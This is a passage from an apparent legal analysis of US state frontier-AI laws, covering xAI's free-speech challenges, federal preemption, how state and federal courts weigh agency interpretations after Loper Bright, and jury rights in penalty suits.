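Bernal thought the law probably regulates commercial speech, because it helps people choose between competing models. He saw "nothing political" in, for example, a consumer wanting to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data. He was inclined to think the disclosures would pass the *Zauderer* test, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He saw a "distinct possibility", though not a likelihood, that xAI would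 win under *Central Hudson*. Evidence might later show that the summaries do little to help consumers or that California could have required less.

Bernal gave xAI more encouragement on this claim than on the other two. *When Courts Become the Regulator*, by the law firm Jones Walker, stresses that he only refused emergency relief and did not rule that the law was constitutional.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in March. California told the appeals judges that the law advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency, Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) argued in a supporting brief that Bernal had used too strict a test, because the Ninth Circuit has already extended *Zauderer* beyond misleading advertising. It compared the summaries to ingredient labels, and recalled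 that xAI's own lawyer had likened training data to ingredients when arguing about trade secrets. xAI argues that it has no commercial motive to make the disclosures, so they cannot be commercial speech. The nonprofit answered that cigarette makers have no commercial motive to print health warnings either.

The judges heard argument on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

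### Is a safety framework a statement of fact or of opinion?

xAI's most useful precedent is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a case brought by another of Musk's companies. California had required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories of content such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and reversed a lower court's refusal to block those reports. As Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology summarise the ruling, a platform's existing terms and policies might count as commercial speech. The problem was that the state made companies express "opinions about and reasons for those policies" on politically controversial subjects, in categories the state had chosen.

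AB 2013 doesn't look much like that, since it mostly requires information about the contents and origins of data. SB 53 is closer. California chose which topics a framework must cover and how to define catastrophic risk, and experts still disagree about how likely a model would be to kill people if it escaped its developer's control. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit would not let California require a cancer warning for a weedkiller whose dangers scientists disputed. A developer could argue that having to write a framework forces it to take a position on a similar dispute.

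But SB 53 doesn't require a particular message. A developer can write that it considers a risk remote, set its own thresholds and explain what it does about them. Much of what developers publish under the law is a factual account of their procedures, and the largest developers were publishing such accounts before the law required it. These accounts also describe product safety, a common subject of compulsory disclosure.

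The state could also cite *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit treated an Oregon law's compulsory reports on drug prices as commercial speech. Drug makers sent those reports to an agency, which published whatever was not a trade secret. SB 53 also requires companies to send incident reports and summaries of internal risk to an agency, and makes even less of that material public. The comparison is imperfect because buyers use a drug's price to evaluate a purchase, while a plan for preventing a mass-casualty attack mainly interests people other than the buyer.

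A framework seems closer to factual disclosure than to the reports in *X Corp.* The part of SB 53 most open to challenge is probably the requirement that a developer publish a "justification" when it materially changes its framework, because the developer must give reasons as well as facts. A court could strike down that requirement and leave the rest of the law in place.

A free-speech claim doesn't directly challenge the duty to comply with a framework, because that duty regulates conduct. But if a court struck down the duty to write and publish frameworks, companies might have no framework to comply with. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad free-speech ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, while a ruling on vagueness or trade secrets would threaten them less. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation,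 which supports California in the case, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low".

### How can a company lose its challenge and still win a lighter duty?

When a law has two plausible readings and one of them may be unconstitutional, courts usually choose the other. This keeps the law in force but often narrows it. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the former chief executive of Enron argued that a federal ban on depriving people of "honest services" was too vague. The Supreme Court kept the ban but limited it to bribes and kickbacks. Skilling had taken neither, so the ban didn't cover what he had done.

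The same could happen with AB 2013. xAI posted what it called a "high-level, limited disclosure" as a precaution, and told Bernal it feared that California would find this insufficient. If the Ninth Circuit upholds the law on the ground that a summary can be general, xAI may be able to leave its page as it is. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, which supports the law, also called the requirement "modest" and stressed how little a developer has to reveal. This argument makes the law easier to defend, but it would also make it harder for the attorney general to demand more detail later.

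A federal court's narrow reading of a California law isn't final, because California's courts decide what the state's laws mean. A federal judge can adopt a narrow reading only if the text readily allows it, and can sometimes ask the state's highest court what the law means. In *Volokh v. James* (2025), a challenge to a New York law on how online platforms handle hateful content, the federal appeals court in New York asked the state's highest court to interpret the law because its constitutionality depended on what it required platforms to write.

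A judge worried that SB 53 forces developers to state opinions might read it narrowly, requiring a developer only to describe the procedures it already has, without defending them. This reading would conflict with the legislature's instruction to construe the act liberally, but judges generally give priority to avoiding a constitutional problem. A developer could therefore lose its challenge and still be allowed to publish a thinner framework than the legislature expected.

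### What happened to Colorado's AI law?

Colorado's 2024 AI act, SB 24-205, addressed algorithmic discrimination, not catastrophic risk. It required developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and lending, to take "reasonable care" to protect people from such discrimination. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the act took effect. Its six constitutional claims included the argument that building a model is an "expressive act" and that Colorado was therefore forcing the company to change its message (JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*). xAI also relied on due process, equal protection and the constitutional limits on state interference with interstate commerce, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026).

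The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case two weeks later. It argued that the act violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. This was the federal government's first attempt to overturn a state AI law under an executive order that President Trump issued in December 2025.

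Colorado never had to answer these claims in court. Its attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a pause, and a magistrate judge agreed on 27 April. The order protected companies from penalties for anything they did until two weeks after a ruling on the injunction xAI planned to request (Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026)). HR Dive (2026) reported that xAI would request it only after Colorado issued rules or changed the law.

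On 14 May, Colorado repealed the act and replaced it with a new one that takes effect in January 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). The attorney general scheduled a 26 October hearing on rules, and the lawsuit was still open in October (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026).

The pro-business Washington Legal Foundation (2026) counted the case as a first win for the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force. It was a practical win, since the old act never took effect, but no judge ruled on the constitutional claims. The suit doesn't fully explain the repeal, because Colorado's legislators had already postponed the act once. The department's equal protection argument would be no use against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, which don't regulate discrimination, but the claim that building a model is a form of expression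 could be useful against them.

### Can federal law displace the state laws?

Federal law overrides a state law if Congress says it does, if a company can't obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. All three require a valid federal statute or an agency rule made under one, so an executive order can't override a state law by itself.

President Trump's December order told agencies to look for existing powers they could use to displace state AI laws. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when its authority over deceptive practices overrides them. The Washington Legal Foundation reported that by June 2026 the FTC had missed its deadline and the FCC was still waiting for a late report from the Commerce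 Department. A federal disclosure standard would be the most direct threat to SB 53, which consists largely of disclosure duties. In July the administration published a proposal aimed at state AI laws, but the law it named was the one Colorado had just repealed (Sequeira, 2026, in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

Supporters of a single federal standard argue that developers sell the same model in every state and shouldn't have to follow several versions of the same rule. The states reply that federal agencies lack the power to impose one. In December 2025, California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general told the FCC that it has no authority over information services like AI and so can't displace state laws about them (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). The FCC had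 cited a statute that stops states from blocking telecommunications services, which is hard to apply to a rule about publishing a safety framework. In 2025, Congress considered and dropped a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which also suggests that existing federal law doesn't already prevent states from enforcing them.

A developer could instead argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce, an argument that doesn't depend on a federal statute. The Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California rule on pork sold in the state even though most of the affected farms were elsewhere.

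### Has anyone challenged SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315?

No developer appears to have sued over any of the three by early December 2026. xAI sued over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, and the next day it published a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", the kind of document SB 53 requires.

Developers have less reason to challenge these laws. They choose most of what goes into their frameworks, so they can leave out promises they dislike, and they can redact their secrets. A developer would also find it awkward to tell a judge that a law is impossible to understand after publishing a document to comply with it. xAI's appeal may also produce a free-speech ruling that other companies can use without the cost or publicity of suing.

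SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, so a developer that asked for an injunction now would have trouble explaining the delay. The New York and Illinois laws start on 1 January 2027, and a company that sued over them in the last weeks of 2026 could face the objection that defeated xAI in Minnesota. The company could still raise its constitutional arguments later as a defence.

### When does a lack of fair notice defeat a penalty?

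Even a valid law may be too unclear to justify punishing a company for what it did before the law was clarified. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Federal Communications Commission had changed its policy so that a single swear word or a moment of nudity could count as indecent, then applied the new policy to earlier broadcasts. The Supreme Court threw out the commission's findings against the broadcasters because the commission hadn't given them fair notice. The Court didn't decide whether the policy violated free speech, and left the commission free to apply it to later broadcasts.

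Under SB 53, this defence would work best against a penalty for an unreported incident. If the attorney general rejected the Office of Emergency Services' view of the Hugging Face attack, a developer that had relied on that view when deciding not to report a later incident could argue that the state had misled it. OpenAI could not make this argument, because its reporting deadline had probably passed before the office gave its view.

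The defence that wording was unclear is much weaker for a developer that wrote the words itself, especially if it knew they were ambiguous. A state can also reply, as the Supreme Court reasoned in *Flipside*, that a business in doubt should have asked what the law required. That reply is weaker in California, where no agency has a procedure for answering such questions. In New York, a developer that ignores a clear rule from the state's new AI office will find it hard to claim that it lacked notice.

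## How much weight do state courts give to a state agency's reading?

The California Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August 2026 that the Hugging Face attack was not reportable, and agencies in New York and Illinois will soon face similar questions. Each state's courts have their own rules for how much weight to give a state agency's reading of a law. *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision that ended *Chevron* deference, doesn't settle the question because it concerns federal agencies reading federal statutes. A federal judge who hears a case under a state AI law is supposed to read the law as that state's highest court would.

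### California's test

The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Yamaha Corp. of America v. State Bd. of Equalization* (1998). Yamaha stored musical instruments in a California warehouse without paying tax on them, then gave some away to musicians and dealers in other states. The state's tax board charged the company about $700,000 on its promotional gifts. In court, the board relied on a short summary of its lawyers' views, first published in 1963, under which a gift is taxable if the donor gives up control of it in California. An appeal court treated that summary as decisive. The Supreme Court held that the appeal court had given the summary too much weight and sent the case back.

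The court distinguished between making law and interpreting it. If the legislature has delegated some of its lawmaking power to an agency, the agency's rules bind courts much as a statute does. A judge asks only whether a rule falls within the delegated power and is reasonably necessary to carry out the statute's purpose. When an agency merely interprets a statute, it is giving a legal opinion. The judge must decide independently what the statute means, using that opinion as one aid among several.

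How much an interpretation counts depends on how the agency reached it and what it knows. It counts for more if:

- the wording is technical or open-ended and the agency has relevant expertise;
- senior officials considered the question carefully, ideally after asking the public for comments;
- the agency has held the same view consistently, starting close to when the law passed.

The court gives less weight to an advice letter from one staff member and no weight to a view that keeps changing. It took much of this from *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), in which the US Supreme Court weighed a federal official's views on working time according to their "power to persuade".

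Justice Stanley Mosk, in a concurring opinion that two other justices joined, noted that California requires an agency to follow a formal procedure, with public notice and comment, before it adopts a general policy on what a law means. If the agency skips that procedure, courts ignore the policy, however expert the agency is. For this reason, the state's Supreme Court gave no weight to a labour agency's written policy on overtime for maritime workers in *Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw* (1996). Advice about a single case doesn't need the procedure. The Office of Emergency Services can therefore tell one developer what it thinks of one incident, but if it posted the same view online as a policy for every developer, a court might disregard it.

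California's courts have since applied independent judgment to one of the few agencies that had been exempt from it. In the California Supreme Court's *Center for Biological Diversity, Inc. v. Public Utilities Com* (2025), environmental groups challenged a decision by the state's utilities regulator to cut what households earn for solar power they send to the grid. A 1968 precedent required courts to accept the regulator's reading of its statute if that reading bore a "reasonable relation" to the statute's language and purposes. The court held that this test no longer applied to most of the regulator's decisions, because the legislature had widened judicial review of them in the late 1990s. According to Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects “Uniquely Deferential” Standard For Review Of Decisions* (2025), the ruling was unanimous.

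A judge who owes an agency no deference may still conclude that it read the law correctly, and the agency eventually won both disputes. The appeal court upheld Yamaha's tax when it reconsidered the case in 1999, according to Sales Tax Institute's *California court finds promotional items taxable* (2000). An appeal court also upheld the solar decision in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Appeals Court Upholds State’s Rooftop Solar Policy* (2026).

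California's attorney general can also publish formal opinions on what a law means, at the request of legislators and certain other officials but not companies. These opinions don't bind courts, but courts give them great weight, partly because they presume that legislators know about the opinions and would have changed the law if they disagreed. The California Supreme Court took that view in *California Association of Psychology Providers v. Rank* (1990).

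Courts give much less weight to an argument that a state lawyer first makes in a lawsuit. In *Yamaha*, the court recalled an earlier case in which it had dismissed the tax board's view as "merely its litigating position". If Attorney General Rob Bonta wants his reading of SB 53 to carry weight, he would do better to publish it in a formal opinion well before he sues anyone under the act.

### New York's test

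In New York, the weight depends on the kind of question the agency answered. Under *Kurcsics v. Merchants Mutual Insurance Co.* (1980), courts accept any rational agency reading when interpreting or applying the law requires knowledge of how an industry works or an evaluation of factual data. They give the agency much less weight on a question of "pure statutory reading", because a judge can work out what the legislature meant at least as well as the agency can.

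*Kurcsics* was about how to calculate benefits under New York's no-fault insurance law, which paid injured drivers for lost earnings, less 20%, up to $1,000 a month. The superintendent of insurance had issued a regulation that subtracted the 20% from the $1,000 limit, so nobody could receive more than $800. The state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, rejected the regulation and subtracted the 20% from the driver's actual earnings instead. The superintendent's department later became part of the Department of Financial Services, which will house the new AI office.

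The Department of Financial Services has had more success defending flexible standards in court. It required people who sell life insurance and annuities to act in the customer's "best interest". An intermediate court struck the rule down as too vague, but the Court of Appeals reinstated it in *Independent Insurance Agents & Brokers of New York v. Department of Financial Services* (2022).

New York's courts also defer to an agency's reading of its own rules unless that reading is irrational or unreasonable. In *Andryeyeva v. New York Health Care* (2019), the Court of Appeals accepted the labour department's long-standing reading of its wage order as applied to home care aides working 24-hour shifts. If the AI office makes a rule about incident reporting, courts could give its later guidance on that rule more weight than its guidance on the statute.

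### Illinois's test

Of the three states, Illinois gives an agency's reading the most weight, at least in principle. Its courts interpret statutes for themselves, but they give substantial weight to the administering agency's reading when a statute is ambiguous. The Illinois Supreme Court said in *Hadley v. Illinois Department of Corrections* (2007) that it would not replace an agency's reasonable reading with its own.

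The agency still lost that case. Illinois law exempted indigent prisoners from a $2 fee for medical visits, and the prison department had written a rule that narrowed the exemption. The court held the rule invalid because it conflicted with the statute. In practice, the weight an agency's reading gets depends heavily on whether the judge finds the statute ambiguous.

Neither New York's nor Illinois's highest court appears to have abandoned its test since *Chevron* ended.

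### What may each agency decide under the AI laws?

California delegated very little to its agencies. The Department of Technology must begin yearly reviews by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists only three definitions to which the department may recommend changes: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The list doesn't include "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident". The Office of Emergency Services has a narrow power to accept equivalent federal reporting rules, but that power doesn't let it define those two terms either.

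*Yamaha* offers some support for inferring a wider power from SB 53's open-ended language. Mosk wrote there that courts may find an implied delegation where a statute is broadly worded and also authorises the agency to make rules. But legislators removed the attorney general's proposed power over definitions before they passed SB 53, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted. That makes it hard to argue that they meant to give a similar power to another office without saying so. A court also would not defer to the Office of Emergency Services about the extent of its own powers. The law firm Horvitz & Levy quotes the 2025 solar ruling, in which the Supreme Court said that courts "review independently whether an agency has lawmaking authority".

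Under the text published by the New York State Senate, New York's office may adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". It may also consider new reporting or publication duties, for example on what a company must disclose after an incident or whether it must send the office its framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes these powers as broad. Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed wide duties "without adequate specificity", and the office could now supply some of that detail.

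Even a broad grant of authority has limits. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the Court of Appeals struck down a state council's restrictions on indoor smoking because the council had made a policy choice that belonged to the legislature. A New York rule that barred companies from releasing dangerous models would probably fail for the same reason, especially since legislators deleted a ban of that kind from the RAISE Act. A rule that explained when an incident is reportable would be much more likely to survive a challenge.

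Illinois chose the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security to administer its act, in consultation with the attorney general (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)). The engrossed text of SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly) contains no general rulemaking power. The agency sets up the reporting system and lists on its website any federal requirements that a developer may follow instead of the state's. Illinois sets stricter conditions for listing than California does, because the federal scheme must also require independent audits. But a developer that qualifies is treated as complying with the whole Illinois act, not just its reporting rules. If Congress passed a strong enough law, the agency's decision to list it could matter more than any definition the agency wrote.

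As of early December 2026, no agency appears to have issued a rule or published guidance on disputed terms under any of the three laws. New York's rules may take a while. The Department of Financial Services formally proposed rules on "buy now, pay later" loans in July 2026, fourteen months and two rounds of consultation after that law passed (Cooley's *NYDFS Proposes Rules to Enact Buy Now, Pay Later Statute*). At the same pace, counting from the March 2026 amendment, the AI office would propose its first rules in about May 2027. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 whether or not any rules exist, unlike the loan law, which doesn't take effect until the department adopts its rules.

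### One phrase in three states

Suppose a state agency official writes to a developer that an incident shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" only if it reveals a dangerous ability that the developer's last risk assessment missed. After public consultation, the agency adopts the same test as a formal rule. An attorney general then sues a developer for failing to report an incident involving an ability the developer already knew about.

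In California, the letter would probably carry little weight. The phrase is technical and open-ended, which favours the agency, but a single official wrote the letter and the view is not long-standing. A court could also question the expertise of the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. The office has started to hire people who know the field, including Michael Chen, who helped to write the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues. A carefully reasoned opinion from such staff would deserve more respect than an unexplained conclusion like the one the office gave in August.

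The formal rule might not help California's office much more, because the legislature never gave the office power to define the phrase. A court would most likely refuse to treat the rule as binding law. At best, the court would treat it as the office's opinion, improved by public consultation, and still interpret the phrase independently.

In New York, the weight would depend largely on whether the judge saw the question as legal or technical. The letter would count for little on whether the law compares an incident with the developer's last assessment or with something else, because that seems to be purely a question of statutory interpretation. The office could expect more deference on whether a particular incident revealed a new ability, which depends on test results and technical inference. That deference would be strongest if a court were reviewing the office's own decision, but in a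 penalty case the attorney general is the plaintiff, and the office may not have made a decision.

New York's formal rule would probably settle what the phrase means, because the legislature authorised the office to implement the act and the rule would be a rational way to make a vague condition workable. A developer could still challenge the rule as inconsistent with the statute. The developer would have a stronger case if the rule counted every improvement in a model's abilities, since that would make the word "materially" almost redundant.

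The letter might be most useful in Illinois, because the phrase is plainly ambiguous, the agency administers the act, and its reading is at least reasonable. But the state's administrative procedure law bars an agency from relying on a general rule that it hasn't properly filed, so a developer could object if the agency applied its letter to everyone as policy. Adopting a formal rule would also be a problem, since SB 315 gives the agency no general rulemaking power. An Illinois court might refuse to enforce the reading as a rule but still accept it as the agency's view.

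The attorney general's position could change these results. Illinois developers must report incidents to both the agency and the attorney general, so the two offices have reason to agree on a reading early. If California's attorney general sued based on a reading that the Office of Emergency Services had rejected, the judge would have to weigh two conflicting official readings, neither of which would carry much authority.

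The deadlines also affect how the phrase applies. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give it 72 hours after it knows enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has happened. New York's 72 hours can also start when the developer determines that one has happened. In those two states, a court would have to ask whether the facts supported a reasonable belief that the risk had materially increased, even if later evidence showed that it had not.

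### Would a judge or a jury decide?

A judge decides what a statute means, even in a jury trial. The judge explains the law to the jurors, who apply it to the evidence. But if the judge reads them the phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" without defining it, much of the interpretation is left to them. A valid agency rule would give the judge something more precise to tell them.

A jury might sometimes also interpret a developer's framework. In *City of Hope National Medical Center v. Genentech* (2008), the California Supreme Court let a jury decide what a contract meant because its meaning depended on conflicting evidence of what the parties had intended. A framework isn't a contract, but a dispute over what OpenAI meant in its framework could also depend on conflicting evidence, such as drafts and emails.

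None of the three acts expressly gives a developer a right to a jury. The US Constitution's guarantee of a jury in civil cases doesn't bind state courts, so whether a developer has that right depends on each state's law.

California's constitution protects the right to a jury trial as it existed in 1850, so courts ask whether a modern claim resembles those that juries or judges decided then. SB 53 provides only for a money penalty, unlike the Unfair Competition Law at issue in *Nationwide Biweekly*, and courts traditionally sent suits for a fixed sum of money to a jury. A developer would therefore have a better claim to a jury under SB 53 than under the Unfair Competition Law, though the answer is uncertain.

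The attorney general could try to avoid a jury by basing a UCL claim on SB 53. If he also sued under SB 53 directly, the judge could hear the UCL claim first and make findings that left a jury little to decide.

New York's civil practice rules generally allow a jury where the plaintiff's facts would support a judgment "for a sum of money only". A suit for a RAISE Act penalty fits that description fairly well. If the attorney general mainly wanted an injunction under another statute, the developer's claim to a jury would be weaker. Illinois courts usually find no right to a jury for statutory claims that did not exist at common law, unless the statute provides one. The Illinois Supreme Court applied that rule to the state's consumer fraud law in *Martin v. Heinold Commodities* (1994). SB 315 provides no right to a jury, so a judge would probably decide the whole case.

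Agencies can impose some smaller penalties without going to court first. After notice and a hearing, the New York office and the Illinois agency can fine a large developer $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement. These statements identify the company, its owners and its contacts, so people won't learn much from the fines about what "catastrophic risk" means.

### Do courts read such a law broadly or narrowly?

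Courts often broadly interpret laws that protect the public and narrowly interpret laws that punish people. The AI laws both protect and punish. A developer would argue that a million-dollar penalty is a punishment, so the developer should get the benefit of any doubt. The attorney general would answer that the penalty is there to prevent mass deaths.

In California, the attorney general has the better argument. The state's Supreme Court considered a similar conflict in *People ex rel. Lungren v. Superior Court* (1996), about lead that leached from taps into drinking water. The manufacturers wanted a strict reading because the law carried civil penalties, but the court favoured the law's protective purpose and held that it covered water in household taps. SB 53 also includes an instruction to construe it liberally.

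That instruction doesn't decide every doubtful case, because a court first has to identify the purpose. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as taking a "very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency. The findings in AGORA's copy of the act call for a balance between AI's benefits and "the potential for material risks". A developer could cite both to argue that legislators wanted useful information about serious dangers, not a report on every unusual event in a laboratory. The attorney general could reply that if the purpose is transparency, a court should read a reporting duty broadly.

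The New York act and the engrossed Illinois text contain no instruction to read them liberally, so developers there can more easily argue for a narrow reading. But New York's legislators declared that they intended "to create more transparency" and that timely incident reports are "essential" to public safety, and the attorney general could cite those statements in response. Judges in either state could also read the duty to report broadly while resolving doubts about the size of the penalty in the developer's favour.

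## Would federal courts defer to a federal AI regulator?

Congress has not yet passed a safety law for frontier AI. Three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and developers' disputes with it would go to federal court, under federal rules of deference rather than the states'. A judge would consider the regulator's reading of the statute but would not have to accept it. The regulator could expect much more deference on scientific judgments and on any term Congress had expressly told it to define.

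### How *Chevron* worked and why it ended

For forty years, federal judges used a two-step test to review an agency's reading of a statute it administered. They first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, they applied Congress's answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, they had to accept the agency's reading as long as it was reasonable, even if they would have chosen a different one.

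The Supreme Court created this test in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The Clean Air Act regulated each "stationary source" of pollution, which could mean a whole factory or each chimney. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) chose the whole factory, so a company could replace one piece of equipment without a new permit if the factory's total emissions did not rise. The Court found that Congress had not settled what the term meant and accepted the EPA's reading. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that the test assumed Congress wants the agency to decide when it leaves a statute ambiguous.

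The Court rejected that assumption on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, by six votes to three. Herring fishing companies had challenged a federal rule that made them pay for the observers they had to carry on their boats. Chief Justice John Roberts left the payment question undecided and based the ruling on section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how courts review agencies, under which the court "shall decide all relevant questions of law". He concluded that a statute has a "single, best meaning", fixed when Congress passes it, which judges must find however obscure the text is.

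Federal courts still give an agency's reading of a statute *Skidmore* weight, which means they respect it to the extent that it is persuasive. California's courts modelled much of their own test on *Skidmore*. Under both tests, a reading counts for more if the agency adopted it around the time the statute passed and has kept to it since. This would help a new AI regulator defend its first interpretations, but the regulator would lose most of that benefit if the next administration reversed them.

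An agency can still win without *Chevron*. After the fishing dispute went back to the lower courts, a federal judge in Rhode Island upheld the same rule in 2025.

### What do judges still leave to agencies?

Congress can give an agency the power to define a term. One of Roberts's examples was a law that requires nuclear companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", a term the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines by regulation. A judge who reviews such a definition decides how far the agency's power extends and whether the agency reasoned properly within those limits, not whether the definition is the best one.

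Two rulings on overtime pay show how courts review an agency's rules when a law gives it the power to define terms. Federal law exempts executive, administrative and professional employees from overtime, and tells the Labor Department to "define and delimit" those terms. In *Mayfield v. Department of Labor* (2024), a federal appeals court upheld a rule that limited the exemption to employees earning at least $684 a week. Two months later, a federal judge in Texas struck down a newer rule with a much higher minimum. The judge reasoned that the law exempts people because of the work they do, and that such a high minimum would largely replace that test with a salary test. The department had the power to define the terms in both cases, but the judge found that the newer rule went beyond what they could mean.

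Judges also defer on technical facts and predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no significant radiation. Nobody could prove this, since no permanent storage site existed. The Supreme Court unanimously accepted the assumption, reasoning that a court must be at its most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science".

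Since *Loper Bright*, courts have still deferred to agencies on some questions of how a law applies to particular facts. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway in Utah. An appeals court had blocked it because the government's environmental study, at more than 3,600 pages, didn't adequately cover oil drilling and refining elsewhere. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Federal law requires such a study to be "detailed", and Justice Brett Kavanaugh explained that a court can decide what that word means but should mostly let the agency judge whether a particular study is detailed enough.

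The same division would apply to AI. Suppose a federal regulator concluded from test results that a model could help a novice make a pathogen. If the regulator had considered the evidence and explained its conclusion, a judge would probably accept it, even if the company's scientists disagreed. If the statute applied only to a "foreseeable and material risk", the judge would decide what those words mean.

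### Is "reasonable" ambiguous, or does it grant discretion?

Some lawyers think *Loper Bright* changed less than it seems to. Roberts wrote that Congress can leave agencies flexibility by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Adrian Vermeule of Harvard Law School argued in *Chevron By Any Other Name* (2024) that courts could use this idea to restore much of the old deference. "Reasonable" has one meaning that allows a range of choices, unlike "bank", which is ambiguous because it has two meanings. If a statute tells an official to require reasonable safeguards, its best reading may be that the official can choose among them, and a judge who accepts that choice would then be following *Loper Bright*.

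It is hard to tell which broad words in a statute grant discretion to an agency. Almost any broad word leaves a range of choices, and if all of them granted discretion, *Chevron* deference would be back. It helps to look at whom the sentence addresses. "The Secretary shall require appropriate safeguards" gives the choice to the Secretary. "A developer shall take reasonable care" addresses the developer and does not mention an agency, and judges and juries have applied that standard in negligence cases for centuries without an agency's help.

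An agency's discretion has limits even when a statute leaves a judgment to it. Congress had told the EPA to regulate certain power plant emissions if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the agency could not ignore cost in making that finding.

### How have agencies done in court since 2024?

*The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025), by a University of Kansas law professor, is the most detailed early count of rulings that cite the decision. It covers the first six months after the decision and includes every citing ruling from the Supreme Court (10), federal appeals courts (111) and state courts (28), plus 121 district court rulings that discussed the decision seriously. It leaves out about 150 other district court rulings that only mentioned the case.

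Lower federal courts struck down new agency rules almost 84% of the time and upheld other agency actions, such as orders in individual cases, more than 60% of the time. An AI regulator would start by writing new rules, so the 84% figure looks bad for it. But Craig thinks many of those rules would have been vulnerable anyway. Several of the losses may also come from one controversial rule on sex discrimination in education, which several courts reviewed. The sample excludes rules that nobody challenged, and challengers can often choose a court they expect to be sympathetic.

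*Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017) covers 1,558 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. Agencies won 77% of the time when the court applied *Chevron*, 56% when it applied *Skidmore* and 39% when it gave no deference. Judges may have chosen the less deferential tests when the agency's position was weaker, in which case the gap overstates how much *Chevron* helped. Even so, agencies will probably win less often without it.

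### Does independent judgment harm technical regulation?

Justice Elena Kagan's dissent in *Loper Bright* included AI among the subjects on which she expected courts to play a commanding role, asking, "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?" She argued that Congress cannot foresee every question and that many of the gaps it leaves call for scientific knowledge, such as when a chain of amino acids is long enough to count as a "protein". Agency staff know their subject, while a judge with a few law clerks must learn it from the parties' briefs. Supporters of her view could cite Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion from the day before in *Ohio v. EPA*, a case about smog, which confused nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog, with nitrous oxide, or laughing gas.

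Roberts replied that agencies have no special skill at interpreting statutes, even technical ones. They can put their expertise into a brief, and a judge will give it weight if it is convincing. He also thought *Chevron* made the law unstable, because an agency could change its reading whenever a new president took office.

For example, between 2002 and 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) went back and forth on whether broadband was an "information service", which it could regulate only lightly, or a "telecommunications service", which it could regulate strictly. Courts upheld both classifications under *Chevron*. In January 2025 a federal appeals court applied *Loper Bright*, decided for itself that broadband was an information service, and struck down the FCC's net neutrality rules. Supporters of the rules thought the court was wrong, but internet companies could at least expect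 its interpretation to last.

A developer planning a training run a year ahead benefits from knowing that a definition won't change after an election. But once a court has fixed a term's meaning, the regulator can't change it when the technology changes, and would have to ask Congress to amend the law. Congress may be able to address both concerns by expressly telling the regulator to define technical terms. The regulator could then revise a definition as it learns more, within limits enforced by a judge.

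### Who would define the terms in the federal bills?

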